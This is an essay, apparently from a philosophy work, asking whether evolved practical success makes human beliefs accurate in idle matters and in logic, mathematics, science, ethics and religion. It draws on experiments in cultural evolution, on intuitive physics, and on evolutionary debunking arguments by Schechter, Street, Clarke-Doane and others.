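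Mercier and Altay (2022), in *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?*, argue that rumours, conspiracy theories and other false beliefs that spread from person to person lead to harmful actions less often than it seems. Mercier had described one case in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. In 2016 a rumour spread that criminals were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a rifle to free them. Other people who said they believed the rumour gave the restaurant a one-star review online, although most people would respond differently if they thought children were locked up downstairs.

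This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a belief is reflective is that nobody acts on it. Sperber's account does suggest some independent signs, such as the holder needing to think deliberately to draw any conclusion from the belief. Some false beliefs have also harmed people. Parents who thought that vaccines cause autism left their children unvaccinated, although some of them may have distrusted vaccines first and found this reason afterwards.

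### Paying for the right answer

The economist Bryan Caplan has a different explanation of why false beliefs last, which he calls rational irrationality. He thinks that people enjoy some beliefs for their own sake and keep them as long as being wrong does them little harm. In politics, a voter's mistake does her almost none. Suppose that her favourite policy would leave her $1,000 worse off, and that her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election. Her mistake then costs her a hundredth of a cent on average. Peirce's believer in heaven similarly gets a "cheap pleasure" from a belief that would do him little harm if it were false. Caplan's theory predicts that people will become more accurate when their mistakes harm them more.

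*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that bear on this prediction. American Democrats and Republicans give different answers even to factual questions, such as whether the deficit rose under a particular president. The researchers asked supporters of both parties such questions and offered some of them money for correct answers. According to an early version of the paper, payment reduced the gap between the parties by about 55% in the first experiment and 60% in the second. In part of the second experiment, the researchers also paid people a smaller amount for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment. Caplan welcomes the results as new evidence for his view in his blog post *The Myth of the Rational Voter*.

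An example shows why the second kind of payment matters. Suppose a question has five possible answers, and a voter gets 20 cents' worth of satisfaction from giving the one that flatters her party. She is 70% sure that an unflattering answer is correct and thinks the flattering one has a 10% chance. If nobody pays her, she gives the flattering answer. If a correct answer earns $1, the unflattering answer is worth 70 cents to her on average and the flattering one only 30, so she switches. Now take a voter who thinks all five answers are equally likely. Even with the payment, the flattering answer is worth 40 cents to her and any other is worth 20, so she still gives the flattering one. If "don't know" earns 50 cents, she says she doesn't know.

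Neither of these voters has changed her mind. Bullock and colleagues similarly conclude that, among real voters, the gap between the parties in factual beliefs may be "more illusory than real". People offered money along with a question have no time to investigate, so they can learn little that is new, but the money might make them search their memories more carefully and reject a biased first thought. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review article from 2019, adds that some people have no belief about the matter until someone asks, and then make up an answer.

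How much the experiments help Caplan depends on which of these happened. If payment only made people honest, the unpaid participants were insincere, and there was no irrational belief for his theory to explain. That would support step 4, because people would hold fewer idle falsehoods than surveys suggest. If payment made people think harder, Caplan is right, and that would count against step 3, because people would be using their better habits of reasoning only when they had an incentive. An experimenter could test this by asking the same questions again some weeks later without payment. People who had reconsidered should keep their new answers, while people who had only stopped cheering should return to their old ones.

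The payments revealed more ignorance than hidden knowledge. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this. The finding supports half of step 4, since people who admit ignorance have at least avoided a false belief. It doesn't support the claim that most of what people believe about idle questions is true.

### Errors that everyday success leaves standing

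People have no partisan motive for false beliefs about moving objects, and they deal with moving objects every day. In 1980 the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed university students a drawing of a curved metal tube lying flat, seen from above. They asked the students to draw the path of a ball that enters one end at high speed and leaves the other. The ball travels in a straight line after it leaves the tube, because nothing pushes it sideways any more, but many students drew a path that kept curving. Over half of the students, including many who had taken physics courses, made striking mistakes on this and similar problems.

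McCloskey later interviewed people about their answers and found that many had something like a theory. They thought that a moving object contains a force, acquired from whatever set it moving, which gradually runs out. Medieval philosophers called this force impetus. Someone with this theory can play ball games and push furniture successfully, because friction brings most moving things on Earth to a stop. The theory gives the wrong path for a ball leaving a curved tube, but people rarely need to predict that.

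In 1986 Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander asked people about water coming out of a curved garden hose and about the ball. People did better with the hose, presumably because they had used one. But they didn't apply what they knew about water to the ball, even though the two problems have the same solution. General accuracy could be a by-product of successful behaviour only if people made this kind of transfer, from problems where experience has taught them the right answer to problems where it hasn't.

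Learning the right answer in physics lessons doesn't erase the old one. In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge scientific statements true or false as quickly as possible. Some statements were true according to both science and untrained intuition, such as that the Moon goes round the Earth. Others had the same form, but science and intuition disagreed about them, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun. The students were slower and less accurate with the second kind in all ten subjects tested, from astronomy to genetics. Few of them can have doubted that the Earth goes round the Sun, yet the childhood idea still interfered.

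Sperber similarly noticed that people who know the Earth is round may still need a moment to see that an aeroplane can't cross the Atlantic in a straight line. In his terms, their belief that the Earth is round is reflective, while a flat Earth remains intuitive to them. Whether they have given up the false belief depends on which kind of belief one means. They no longer assert it and they get the right answer when they stop to think, but they can slip back into it when they hurry.

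### A faster wheel and the same theories

These studies tested people who were already mistaken. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues set up an experiment to track both practical success and understanding as they developed. Students in Lille had to make a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a movable weight, roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel's speed depended on two things. Weights close to the axle make a wheel easier to spin, and weights towards the top and the downhill side give it a better start.

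The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Faster wheels earned more money. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. In 14 such chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 124 metres per hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum possible speed of about 154. The average test score was 4.6 out of 10 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

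In another 14 chains, students could also write a theory for the next person, but the wheels did not improve any faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that mentioned both factors, while 32 received one about a single factor and 18 received an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about one factor scored better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. They had mostly built the wheels that the theory recommended, so they never saw the other factor's effect.

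The students' mistakes did put them at a disadvantage, since a correct theory would have helped them find the best wheel sooner. But the disadvantage was small once a chain had a good wheel, because the next student could copy it. The !Kung stories about the stars show the same gap between knowing what works and knowing why. *Cultural evolution*, a commentary published in 2021, reports a similar gap among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, whose hunters only partly understood how the design of their bows affects performance in one study.

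The Lyon psychologist François Osiurak, who thinks that technology depends on reasoning about physical objects, criticises the wheel experiment in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. The experiment's test let students answer that two wheels did not differ, which was never correct. Students who expected all three answers to be right equally often might have wasted a third of their choices on that one. Osiurak's team built a copy of the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding did increase along the chain. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, found the same even when participants received only part of the information about earlier attempts.

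The flaw probably wasn't large enough to hide a big improvement. If students wasted a third of their answers throughout, a true gain of three questions would still have appeared as a gain of two. The original results allow for a gain of at most about one question over the whole chain.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) is a useful check because it used the original ten pairs of wheels without the "no difference" option. The study tested 90 people in Gothenburg, in 18 chains of five. Wheels again got faster, but test scores rose only slightly. The participants' written theories, marked out of four, improved by about 0.4 points per generation up to the fourth. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the participants did come to understand the wheel, and that the test failed to measure this because it involved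 comparing wheels, whereas the participants had practised building them.

That is a fair criticism of the test, but the written theories are flawed evidence too, because each participant had read the previous person's theory and could have passed on a good one without working it out. The theories also got worse in the fifth generation. Högberg and colleagues think these participants lost interest because they knew nobody would use what they wrote. If so, people took less trouble to be accurate when nothing depended on it, though their careless writing may not reflect false beliefs.

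### Improvement with nothing to understand

In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex varied how much there was to understand, which avoided the problem of measuring understanding. They ran two experiments on a computer, each with 450 people in 90 chains of five. One group adjusted the weights on a wheel and watched it roll. A second group moved four sliders without knowing what they stood for, but each setting earned what the matching wheel would have earned. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the payoffs at random among the settings, so no rule connected settings to payoffs and people could learn only which settings had paid well.

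Earnings rose in all three groups. In the first experiment, the third group gained about 1.3 pence per generation, about as much as the other groups. They improved because each person could see the last two settings and how much each had paid, keep the better one, and perhaps find an even better one. A chain of people can therefore get better results every generation even when there is no correct theory to find.

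In the first experiment, people with a pattern to exploit earned about 11 pence more per attempt, but part of this gain was luck, because beginners favour symmetrical settings and these happened to suit the wheel. Saral and colleagues removed that advantage in the second experiment by using unequal weights and asking for the slowest wheel that would still roll. People with a pattern then earned about 4 pence more, as much as the third group gained in four generations. Knowing that the task involved a wheel made no detectable difference to earnings in either experiment.

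These results partly settle the dispute. Olivier Morin, a researcher not involved in the 2019 experiment, told Scientific American (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*) that an imperfect understanding of technology is not the same as none, and that learners don't tinker at random. In a reply to Osiurak, Derex and Boyd say they never claimed that reasoning plays no role. Both sides can accept that people use partial knowledge to decide what to try, and that a good result is still poor evidence that they know why it works.

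The difference between copying and understanding matters most when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* uses the example of people who prepare manioc, a root crop, by a traditional method without knowing the reason for each step. The method works as long as nothing changes, but if they have to use other materials, they won't know which steps they can leave out. Similarly, someone who needs a slow wheel can work out how to make one if they know why a compact wheel is fast, but has to start again if they have only copied a fast one. The participants in Lille had only one goal. In the models of perception by Berke and colleagues, having one goal left animals with an inaccurate picture, which having several goals corrected.

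### When a mistake is appealing

False theories can also survive when they lead people to spend more than necessary. In *The emergence and cultural persistence of ineffective solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues asked 480 people to feed nine plants on a screen. Blue nutrients cost 2 units, yellow 6 and red 10, and the best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18 units. Participants worked in chains of four generations of three people each. Each person made six attempts, saw a score after each one, and then wrote advice for the next generation. Newcomers saw the scores and advice of the previous three people, then chose one of them to learn from.

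Half of the participants saw grey plants, and their final scores rose by about 17 points per generation. The others saw the same plants in colour. The colours had no effect on the score, but many of these participants matched the nutrients to them, giving red to red plants and a mixture of blue and red to purple ones. This matching cost about five times as much as the best solution. Final scores in these chains showed no reliable improvement.

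The people with coloured plants chose to learn from the highest scorer 78% of the time, slightly more often than the people with grey plants. But they tried fewer different solutions. Only 52% of their solutions were distinct, compared with 77% for the grey plants. To find out that matching was a waste, they would have had to try not matching, and the random variation the researchers added to the scores made small differences hard to notice.

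A theory doesn't have to be attractive to have this effect. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) gave people theories that ranged from accurate to misleading. Both kinds narrowed the range of solutions people tried and the range of theories they produced, even in conditions that encouraged them to explore.

### Which explanations of spreading accuracy survive

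Of the four mechanisms that might extend accuracy to idle beliefs, shared machinery has the most mixed evidence. People who knew how water leaves a hose didn't apply that knowledge to the ball, and the payment experiments may mean that people think more carefully when money is at stake. But in the slider experiments, people exploited a pattern just as well when they didn't know what it was about. People seem to have a general ability to learn from results, but not to use it automatically everywhere.

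The possibility of future use seems to have had little influence. None of the students in Lille learned how the wheel worked in case it was useful later, and most voters don't learn facts about the deficit in case they need them. This is weak evidence against the mechanism, because the students had no reason to expect another task and the voters had little reason to think the facts would ever help them.

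Inference now seems less effective at correcting false beliefs. People often don't draw practical conclusions from their reflective beliefs, and the people with coloured plants seldom made the comparison that would have corrected them, even though their mistake lost them points on every attempt. People have even less reason to check an idle belief.

Taught standards have the best support. The Earth seems to stand still, but teaching led the students in Shtulman and Valcarcel's experiment to say that it goes round the Sun. People also pass on mistakes through teaching, such as the advice to match colours. Whether teaching makes people more accurate depends on whether anyone along the line could check what they passed on. A physics teacher can roll a ball through a curved tube in front of the class, but Bob's Sunday school teacher has no such demonstration.

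## Does the argument reach logic, mathematics, science, ethics and religion?

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, did not believe it could explain the higher powers of the human mind. Darwin, as Brigham notes, thought selection had shaped both the strengths and the weaknesses of human reasoning. Their disagreement matters most for subjects far removed from survival. Many people cannot apply what they know about a garden hose to a ball in a curved tube, and logic, mathematics, science, ethics and religion are much further removed from the problems our ancestors had to solve to survive than that ball is.

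The by-product argument works for one of these subjects only if results have at some point corrected the habits of reasoning that people bring to it, and those habits suit the subject. Colour vision, by analogy, meets the first condition after many generations of use in daylight, but fails the second under sodium lamps.

### Logic

The statement "every walrus is a walrus" is true because of its form, whatever a walrus is. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Schechter asks why people are mostly right about such statements once they have thought about and discussed them. Nobody can see or touch a logical fact, and on the usual view these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks.

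He answers that people have true beliefs about logic because they are good at deduction, a skill that helped their ancestors. To check the statement "if it is raining, and the path floods whenever it rains, then the path is flooded", a person supposes that it is raining and that the path floods whenever it rains, and infers that the path is flooded. She needs no information about the weather. Beliefs about logic come from deduction that starts from no premises, so anyone who follows valid rules will get them right. The same rules have practical uses. For example, an animal that knows a predator is in one of two groves, and then learns that it is not in the left one, needs to conclude that it is in the other.

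Schechter lists four difficulties for this account. Deduction adds no new information, so it is hard to see how it helped our ancestors. Selection might have favoured ways of reasoning that were useful but not very reliable. Our ancestors needed to reason only about simple matters such as danger and food, but people can now reason about propositions of any complexity on any subject. Finally, survival depended on what worked in the actual world, whereas valid rules work in every possible world.

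He answers that deduction puts information into a form that a person can use. Suppose someone looking for a glass of water believes that it is either here or over there, and then finds that it isn't here. These beliefs already imply that the water is over there, but the person won't walk there until they draw the conclusion.

Some decisions turn out better with slow, careful reasoning. Someone planning a journey or preparing for an emergency has to combine information from many sources, may have a lot to lose, and usually has time to think. Schechter suggests that this kind of long-term planning favoured reliable rules of reasoning, meaning rules that hardly ever lead from true premises to false conclusions.

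The most direct difficulty for the by-product argument is that our ancestors faced a narrow range of problems. Schechter concedes that selection never favoured correct reasoning about the geology of Mars or the best way to make a cheese soufflé. It favoured rules that worked on a limited range of simple propositions and took little effort to store and use. But the rules of this kind that take the least effort work everywhere. Take the rule for inferring "B" from "A or B" and "not A". A mind would need an extra check on what A and B were about to confine the rule to food and predators, and an extra check on their length to confine it to simple propositions. Schechter explains in the same way why the rules would hold in any possible world, since a rule that worked only in this one would need additional conditions.

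General concepts also save effort. A creature that sorted things into 20 kinds but had no general concept of "or" would need 190 separate concepts, one for each pair of kinds, to believe that something belonged to one of two kinds. It would need 20 more if it learned to recognise a 21st kind.

Schechter calls our accuracy about logic "a byproduct of a byproduct". Selection favoured a narrow ability to deduce that needed few resources. A general ability to deduce came with it, and true beliefs about logic came with the general ability. He claims only that this could have happened.

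Whether a deduction is valid depends on its form, not its subject, so a deductive rule that is valid for lions is also valid for stars. This is a better argument for step 2 than the one about asking for evidence. Peirce's rule about copper, by contrast, is less safe when applied to brass.

But people can have a valid rule and fail to use it. Schechter thinks the common errors in Wason's card puzzle are largely slips by people whose underlying rules are sound, and he claims accuracy only for what people believe after reflection and discussion. Cosmides and Tooby would doubt that untrained people have the general rule at all.

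Complexity also causes errors, even for people with perfect rules. A person who gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. If she writes the steps down and a colleague catches nine mistakes in ten, her chance of completing 100 steps without an uncaught mistake rises to about 90%. General rules let people reason about very complicated matters, but people need to check their work to do it reliably.

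### Mathematics

Suppose a creature is hiding in a bush, with one lion to the left and another to the right. It may walk out if it believes that 1 + 1 = 0, but it will stay if it believes that 1 + 1 = 2. The philosopher Richard Joyce concludes that nobody can explain why believing that 1 + 1 = 2 was useful without assuming that it is true. Clarke-Doane disagrees in *Debunking Arguments*.

His objection depends on what arithmetic is about. Mathematical realists hold that some mathematical statements are true independently of human minds and that we should take them at face value, which makes "1 + 1 = 2" a statement about numbers. But the creature's survival depends on a fact about lions. If exactly one lion is on the left, exactly one is on the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two. We can state this fact without mentioning numbers. "There is exactly one lion on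 the left" means that something is a lion on the left and that every lion on the left is that same thing. We can state the rest with similar words, such as "and", "not" and "the same as". So the creature would be just as safe if numbers did not exist, and selection could have favoured useful arithmetic whether or not arithmetic is literally true.

Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied that a fact about lions cannot explain why arithmetic is useful in general, including for counting cliffs. Clarke-Doane suggests replacing the fact about lions with a logical principle about all properties, but he admits that many philosophers find our knowledge of such principles as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic. He also suggests using a separate logical truth for each kind of thing.

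De Cruz (2016), in *Numerical cognition and mathematical realism*, discusses the evolved ability of humans and other animals to detect how many things are in front of them. Biology doesn't settle why this ability is useful. Joyce can attribute its usefulness to the truth of its results, and Clarke-Doane can attribute it to logical facts about the things detected.

Clarke-Doane's objection damages the claim that selection made people right about whether numbers exist. It does much less damage to the claim that selection made them right about how many lions there are, or about seven lions and five lions making twelve. A person can do every sum correctly without knowing what a number is. In the models of perception, selection likewise preserved the differences between things without ensuring that an animal was right about what the things were.

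Most of mathematics is remote from problems of survival such as avoiding lions, though. The philosopher Hartry Field, whose objection Schechter mentions, argues that an evolutionary explanation fails because we test only a small part of mathematics against the world. Everyday habits of thought can mislead us outside that part. For example, we expect a collection to have fewer things in it after we take some away. But if we take the odd numbers away from the whole numbers, the even numbers that remain pair off exactly with all the whole numbers (2 with 1, 4 with 2, 6 with 3, and so on), so in this sense there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Mathematicians discovered this by replacing the everyday idea of "as many" with an exact definition and deducing its consequences. Deduction is also an everyday habit, but it still worked here, and mathematicians could use it to correct the mistaken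 expectation.

Mathematical proofs have to start from axioms, which mathematicians do not prove. One is the axiom of choice, according to which there is a way of choosing one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, however large. Our ancestors' success did not depend on whether this is true of infinite collections.

Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, offers a way to make such disagreements less serious by comparing them to disagreement about Euclid's postulate that through a point outside a line there is exactly one parallel to it. As pure mathematics, geometries with and without the postulate are equally legitimate, and each is right about its own kind of space. If the same is true of sets, mathematicians who choose different axioms are describing different things and can all be right. Accuracy about axioms would then be much easier to achieve,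 but only because there would be fewer ways to be wrong.

### Science

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, use the name "Milvian bridge" for any argument that links true belief to success, in their case evolutionary success. The name comes from the battle of the Milvian Bridge in 312, where the emperor Constantine defeated a rival. Christian tradition attributed his victory to the truth of his beliefs. A subject has a Milvian bridge if its facts are related to the success of beliefs about it in a way that makes it reasonable to accept the beliefs our evolved minds produce.

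Wilkins and Griffiths first build a bridge for common sense, which includes beliefs such as that one has a body and that there are other bodies nearby. Critics object that selection follows fitness and not truth. Wilkins and Griffiths reply that truth and fitness are not competing explanations. Some frogs, for example, signal to each other by waving a hind leg. Biologists can ask whether this signal spread because it is quiet, and so does not attract predators, or because it works in noisy places. The frogs that do it tend to live by fast, noisy streams, which favours the second answer. But it would make no sense to say that the signal spread because it increased fitness *instead of* because it worked in noise, since working in noise was how it increased fitness. In the same way, being right about one's surroundings is how a mind increases fitness. The human brain must have increased fitness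 somehow, because it makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its oxygen.

Wilkins and Griffiths conclude that organisms should get as much relevant truth as their resources allow and tolerate no more error than necessary. The word "relevant" limits this conclusion to matters that affected success. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected to evolutionary explanations of our ability to form theories about the cosmos and subatomic particles, because that ability takes us so far from the circumstances in which selection could have tested it.

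Wilkins and Griffiths agree that nothing directly links calculus or quantum physics to an ancestor's survival, but they argue for an indirect link. If people can trust common sense, they can use it to find its own faults, such as visual illusions and common mistakes in reasoning, and to judge whether a new concept or method is an improvement. The reasons for believing a scientific theory are then just the data and arguments that scientists give for it. On this view, common sense has to be good enough to recognise a better method, but it need not be good at physics. For example, the physicist Arthur Eddington observed that his solid writing table was mostly empty space, which no untrained person would have guessed.

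Instruments extend the senses in a way that people can check. Someone who doubts a telescope can use it to read a distant inscription, then walk over and read it herself. If the two readings agree many times, she has some reason to trust the telescope about the Moon. She still needs a reason to think that what makes it work on Earth also works for the Moon. She can get one from a theory of lenses, which she can test separately. The traveller who found a talkative device on a distant planet had no such reason.

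Experimenters deliberately produce results that can correct our reasoning about questions of no practical importance, where evolution by itself supplied few. For most of history it made no difference to anyone whether brass behaves like copper between the poles of a magnet. A scientist who predicts that it does, and spins a brass disk to find out, makes the success of her prediction depend on the answer, even if being wrong would not affect her survival or reproduction. A result can correct a habit of reasoning as long as it would have been different if the belief were false, and the person notices and cares.

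Other people's criticism removes mistakes that the person who made them cannot see. If each reader overlooks 30% of the errors in an argument, three independent readers will all overlook only 2.7% of them. But if all three share a mistaken theory, they may overlook the same errors, and the second and third readers add little. Criticism works best among people who think differently or can run the experiment themselves. Students in the wheel experiment rarely looked beyond the theories they inherited, and those theories improved little.

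The by-product argument therefore applies to science, but indirectly. Inherited habits let people invent and recognise better methods, and these methods produce most of the accuracy. A society could have the habits without the methods, and it would probably have false beliefs about the stars.

### Ethics

People nearly everywhere believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a kindness deserves one in return. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection had an enormous influence on such judgements. A creature that valued danger and disliked its offspring would have left few descendants. She thinks selection acted directly on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that these tendencies later shaped people's considered judgements. If we had evolved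 to be more like lions, men might have felt obliged to kill other men's children. Darwin wrote that if people lived under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good, or what people ought to do, hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. She presents realists with a dilemma. They can deny that selection had any relation to these truths, but then human moral beliefs could be true only by luck, as a boat left to the wind and tides might happen to reach Bermuda. Or they can say that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths, which she calls the tracking account.

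She rejects the tracking account because there is a simpler explanation. On her "adaptive link" account, a moral judgement connects a situation with a useful response, much as a reflex connects a hot surface with pulling one's hand away. People who thought they should care for their children did care for them, so more of their children survived. This explanation works whether or not they were right. By contrast, we can't explain why believing that a predator is coming helps without mentioning the predator. Street also points out that people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, and many now think this tendency is wrong. The adaptive link account easily explains the tendency, while the tracking account can't explain it as the recognition of a truth.

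#### The by-product reply

A realist might answer that the ability to recognise moral truths is a by-product of some other capacity, like the ability to do astrophysics. Street replies that the same dilemma applies to that other capacity. If it had nothing to do with moral truth, then its producing such a complex and specialised ability would be an extraordinary accident, as it would be if the human eye had resulted from selection for something unrelated. If it did have something to do with moral truth, it must have included a basic ability to recognise it, and the realist has to explain where that came from. Astrophysics does not have this problem, because it extends a basic ability to understand physical surroundings, which was useful to our ancestors.

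Deem (2016), in *Dehorning the Darwinian dilemma for normative realism*, objects that the comparison with the eye begs the question, because it assumes that the ability to make moral judgements arose in the way the eye did. Someone who thinks the ability is a by-product denies this. He adds that Street ignores existing explanations of sophisticated mental traits as by-products. He is right that a complex trait can be a by-product. If Schechter's account is correct, the ability to do advanced logic is an example, but it is related to the useful ability in a way we can explain, since both use the same rules. Deem's objection defeats the comparison with the eye, but it doesn't meet Street's other demand, for an account of what connects the useful ability with moral truth.

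Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to provide one in their 2014 book *The Point of View of the Universe*, and Davies (2015) sets out and criticises their argument. They concede that Street's explanation undermines most moral beliefs, but they think it leaves at least one intact, the belief that each person is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as his own. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick derived this belief from two principles that he considered self-evident. One is that nobody's good is more important than anyone else's "from the point of view... of the Universe". The other is that a rational being must aim at good in general, not only at some part of it.

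A creature that lived by this belief would neglect its own survival and its relatives, so selection could not have favoured the belief directly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people reach it through reason, which evolved for other purposes. They compare the belief to Fermat's last theorem, a statement about whole numbers. The theorem was of no use to our ancestors, but the reasoning ability needed to understand it was useful. Like Schechter, they think a general ability to reason was more likely to evolve than one limited to useful truths. They accept an intuition as highly reliable if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree, and no plausible explanation attributes it to a process unconnected with truth.

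Davies replies that the principle about the universe can be read in two ways. Everyone's good might be equally important because it all matters, or because none of it does. He finds the second reading more persuasive, and if nobody's good matters, aiming at good in general gives nobody a reason to help anyone. A principle can hardly be self-evident if careful people can take it in opposite ways. He also finds it unclear how reason could show that the two starting principles are true. Mathematicians proved Fermat's theorem from other statements, but on Sidgwick's account people simply see that his principles are true.

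If a belief reduces fitness, we can rule out the explanation that selection favoured it, but the belief may still be false. Someone might arrive at impartial benevolence by extending a natural concern for family and friends to everyone, because general rules are simpler. The belief would then be a by-product of general reasoning, but that would not show that it matched an independent moral truth.

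#### What could correct a moral error?

People who are wrong about where to find water go thirsty, but no similar result shows people that they were wrong to value their own group above outsiders. Street remarks that nobody can run into an independent moral truth or fall over it. Her opponents might say that careful reflection corrects moral errors. She answers that people can test a moral judgement only against other moral judgements, together with the facts. If selection distorted all of their moral judgements, the ones they used to correct errors would be distorted too.

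People can discover some errors in their moral thinking. A judge who thinks a harsh punishment is right because it deters crime can learn that it doesn't. Someone who condemns a practice in others but engages in it herself can notice the inconsistency. The by-product argument covers these corrections because they depend on ordinary factual and logical reasoning. But a person could get every non-moral fact right and be consistent while caring about nobody outside her own family. If there are independent moral truths, she could be wrong about them without anything in her experience revealing it.

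The philosopher David Enoch responds that if survival is at least somewhat good, then selection, by favouring beliefs that promote survival, has favoured moral beliefs that are at least partly true. In a joint article with Van Eyghen on religious belief, Bennett calls this argument circular because it uses the moral belief that survival is good to defend moral beliefs. Erik Wielenberg replies that such arguments need only resist a reason for doubt, not give a new reason for belief. That is a fair defence of someone who already trusts some moral beliefs, but the by-product argument was supposed to give an independent reason for trusting them.

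Clarke-Doane thinks ethics is in no worse a position than mathematics. Many philosophers hold that basic truths in both subjects could not have been otherwise, so it makes little sense to apply the usual test for truth-tracking, which asks what we would have believed if those truths had been different. We can still ask whether we could easily have had different beliefs. If selection strongly favoured the ones we have, we could not, so if those beliefs are true, we could not easily have had false ones instead. Clarke-Doane tentatively suggests that learning where a set of beliefs came from undermines the whole set only if it gives us reason to doubt that the beliefs pass such tests.

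The stuck thermometer is a reason to reject this suggestion. If it were in a room where the temperature could only be 72 °F, its reading could not be false, and it could not easily have shown anything else. But someone who learned that it was stuck would no longer have any reason to believe its reading, unless she had another source of information. Moral beliefs could be like that reading, even if they are all true.

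Clarke-Doane's comparison is stronger for mathematical axioms, since no result directly corrects those either. But as Clarke-Doane himself says, practical questions need a single answer in a way that mathematical ones do not. Mathematicians can often treat different axioms as descriptions of different structures, but a person deciding whether to give money to strangers or save it for her children can't do both with the same money.

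Street responds by giving up realism. The philosopher Peter Railton proposes that what is good for a person is whatever she would want herself to want if she knew all the facts. On such a view, better factual reasoning brings her closer to the truth about what is good for her, so the by-product argument would reach much further into ethics. But Clarke-Doane doubts that giving up realism is the natural response. If we find out that the man who told us about a new species of bird is a habitual liar, we stop believing in the bird rather than decide that facts about birds depend on our beliefs.

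### Religion

Wilkins and Griffiths find no Milvian bridge for religious belief, because none of the leading explanations of how it evolved requires it to be true. On one explanation, costly displays of faith show that a person is a committed member of a group and deserves its help. On another, religion makes groups more cooperative. On a third, religion is a side effect of a tendency to look for someone behind every important event. On this view, people see hidden agents behind storms and illnesses for the same reason that an animal flees from every rustle.

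This doesn't show that there are no gods, as Wilkins and Griffiths emphasise. It also doesn't affect some religious claims. Bennett observes that "Muhammad captured Mecca" is a historical claim, which people can investigate with the habits they use for any other event. The dispute is about claims such as "God spoke to Muhammad".

#### The case for a spiritual environment

Van Eyghen defends a bridge between truth and success for some of these claims. He starts with the philosopher William Alston's idea that mystical experiences give people a map of a spiritual environment, much as the senses give them a map of the physical one. If God exists, people with roughly true beliefs about God can interact with him more successfully. Alston held that such interaction makes people more loving and less preoccupied with comfort and status. Van Eyghen argues that a good God would guide people towards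 lives that are good for them, and that people who flourish tend to live longer and protect their children better. True religious beliefs would then have spread partly because they were true.

Van Eyghen limits the claim to broad beliefs, such as that God exists or is loving. A believer may not need the doctrine of the Trinity to benefit from God's love, just as a traveller doesn't need to know what wood a table is made of to eat at it. He suggests that Christians and Muslims could be describing the same reality differently, as animals with different colour vision see the same flower differently.

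One objection is that mystical experience does not allow people to make predictions or check each other's reports. He replies that the same is true of introspection. This reply only partly succeeds. Nobody else can feel a person's headache, but knowing about it helps others predict that she will ask for a painkiller, and people largely agree about what headaches are like. People who report religious experiences, by contrast, describe very different gods.

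#### The case against

Bennett answers that selection works against mistakes about the physical world but not against mistakes about the spiritual world. A person who fails to see a lion may die before she has children, but one who worships the wrong god won't find out until the afterlife, when she has already passed on her habits of thought. Buddhists, Hindus and Christians all flourish although their doctrines conflict, so flourishing can't show which of them is right.

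To test Van Eyghen's proposal, a researcher would have to find out whether people with true religious beliefs have more surviving children than people with false ones, which requires first knowing which beliefs are true. Bennett also objects that Van Eyghen assumes that God exists and wants humans to flourish, when beliefs of this kind are what he is trying to support. Even if selection favoured the broad belief that God is loving, that would not settle what God wants people to do, which is most of what a religion teaches.

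Van Eyghen suggests that existing evidence doesn't show that family ties and social contact account for all the benefits of religion. He may be right, but this isn't evidence that God accounts for the rest. If we would expect believers to flourish whether God helps them or only their neighbours do, their flourishing doesn't favour either possibility. Bennett has the stronger argument, because the by-product argument needs a reason for trusting religious beliefs that doesn't already assume a religious belief, and Van Eyghen shows only how true religious beliefs could have helped people if there is a God of a certain kind.

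#### Arguments for God's existence

People also reach religious conclusions by argument, and both Van Eyghen and Wilkins and Griffiths allow for this. One old argument is that everything that begins to exist has a cause, that the universe began to exist, and that the universe therefore has a cause. The by-product argument supports trusting people's ability to see that the conclusion follows, but it gives much less support to the first premise. People formed the habit of looking for causes by dealing with things inside the universe, such as footprints and fires, where a wrong guess often led to failure. They have had no such correction when guessing about the causes of universes. The habit may not be reliable when applied to the universe as a whole, and no one can test whether it is.

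Darwin's conviction that the universe is not the result of chance is open to the same doubt. If it was a bare intuition, it came from a habit of thought that no result had ever corrected. If he had an argument for it, he could trust his logic but would still need a way to check his premises.

### The five subjects compared

The boundary of the by-product argument runs through most of these subjects and not neatly between them.

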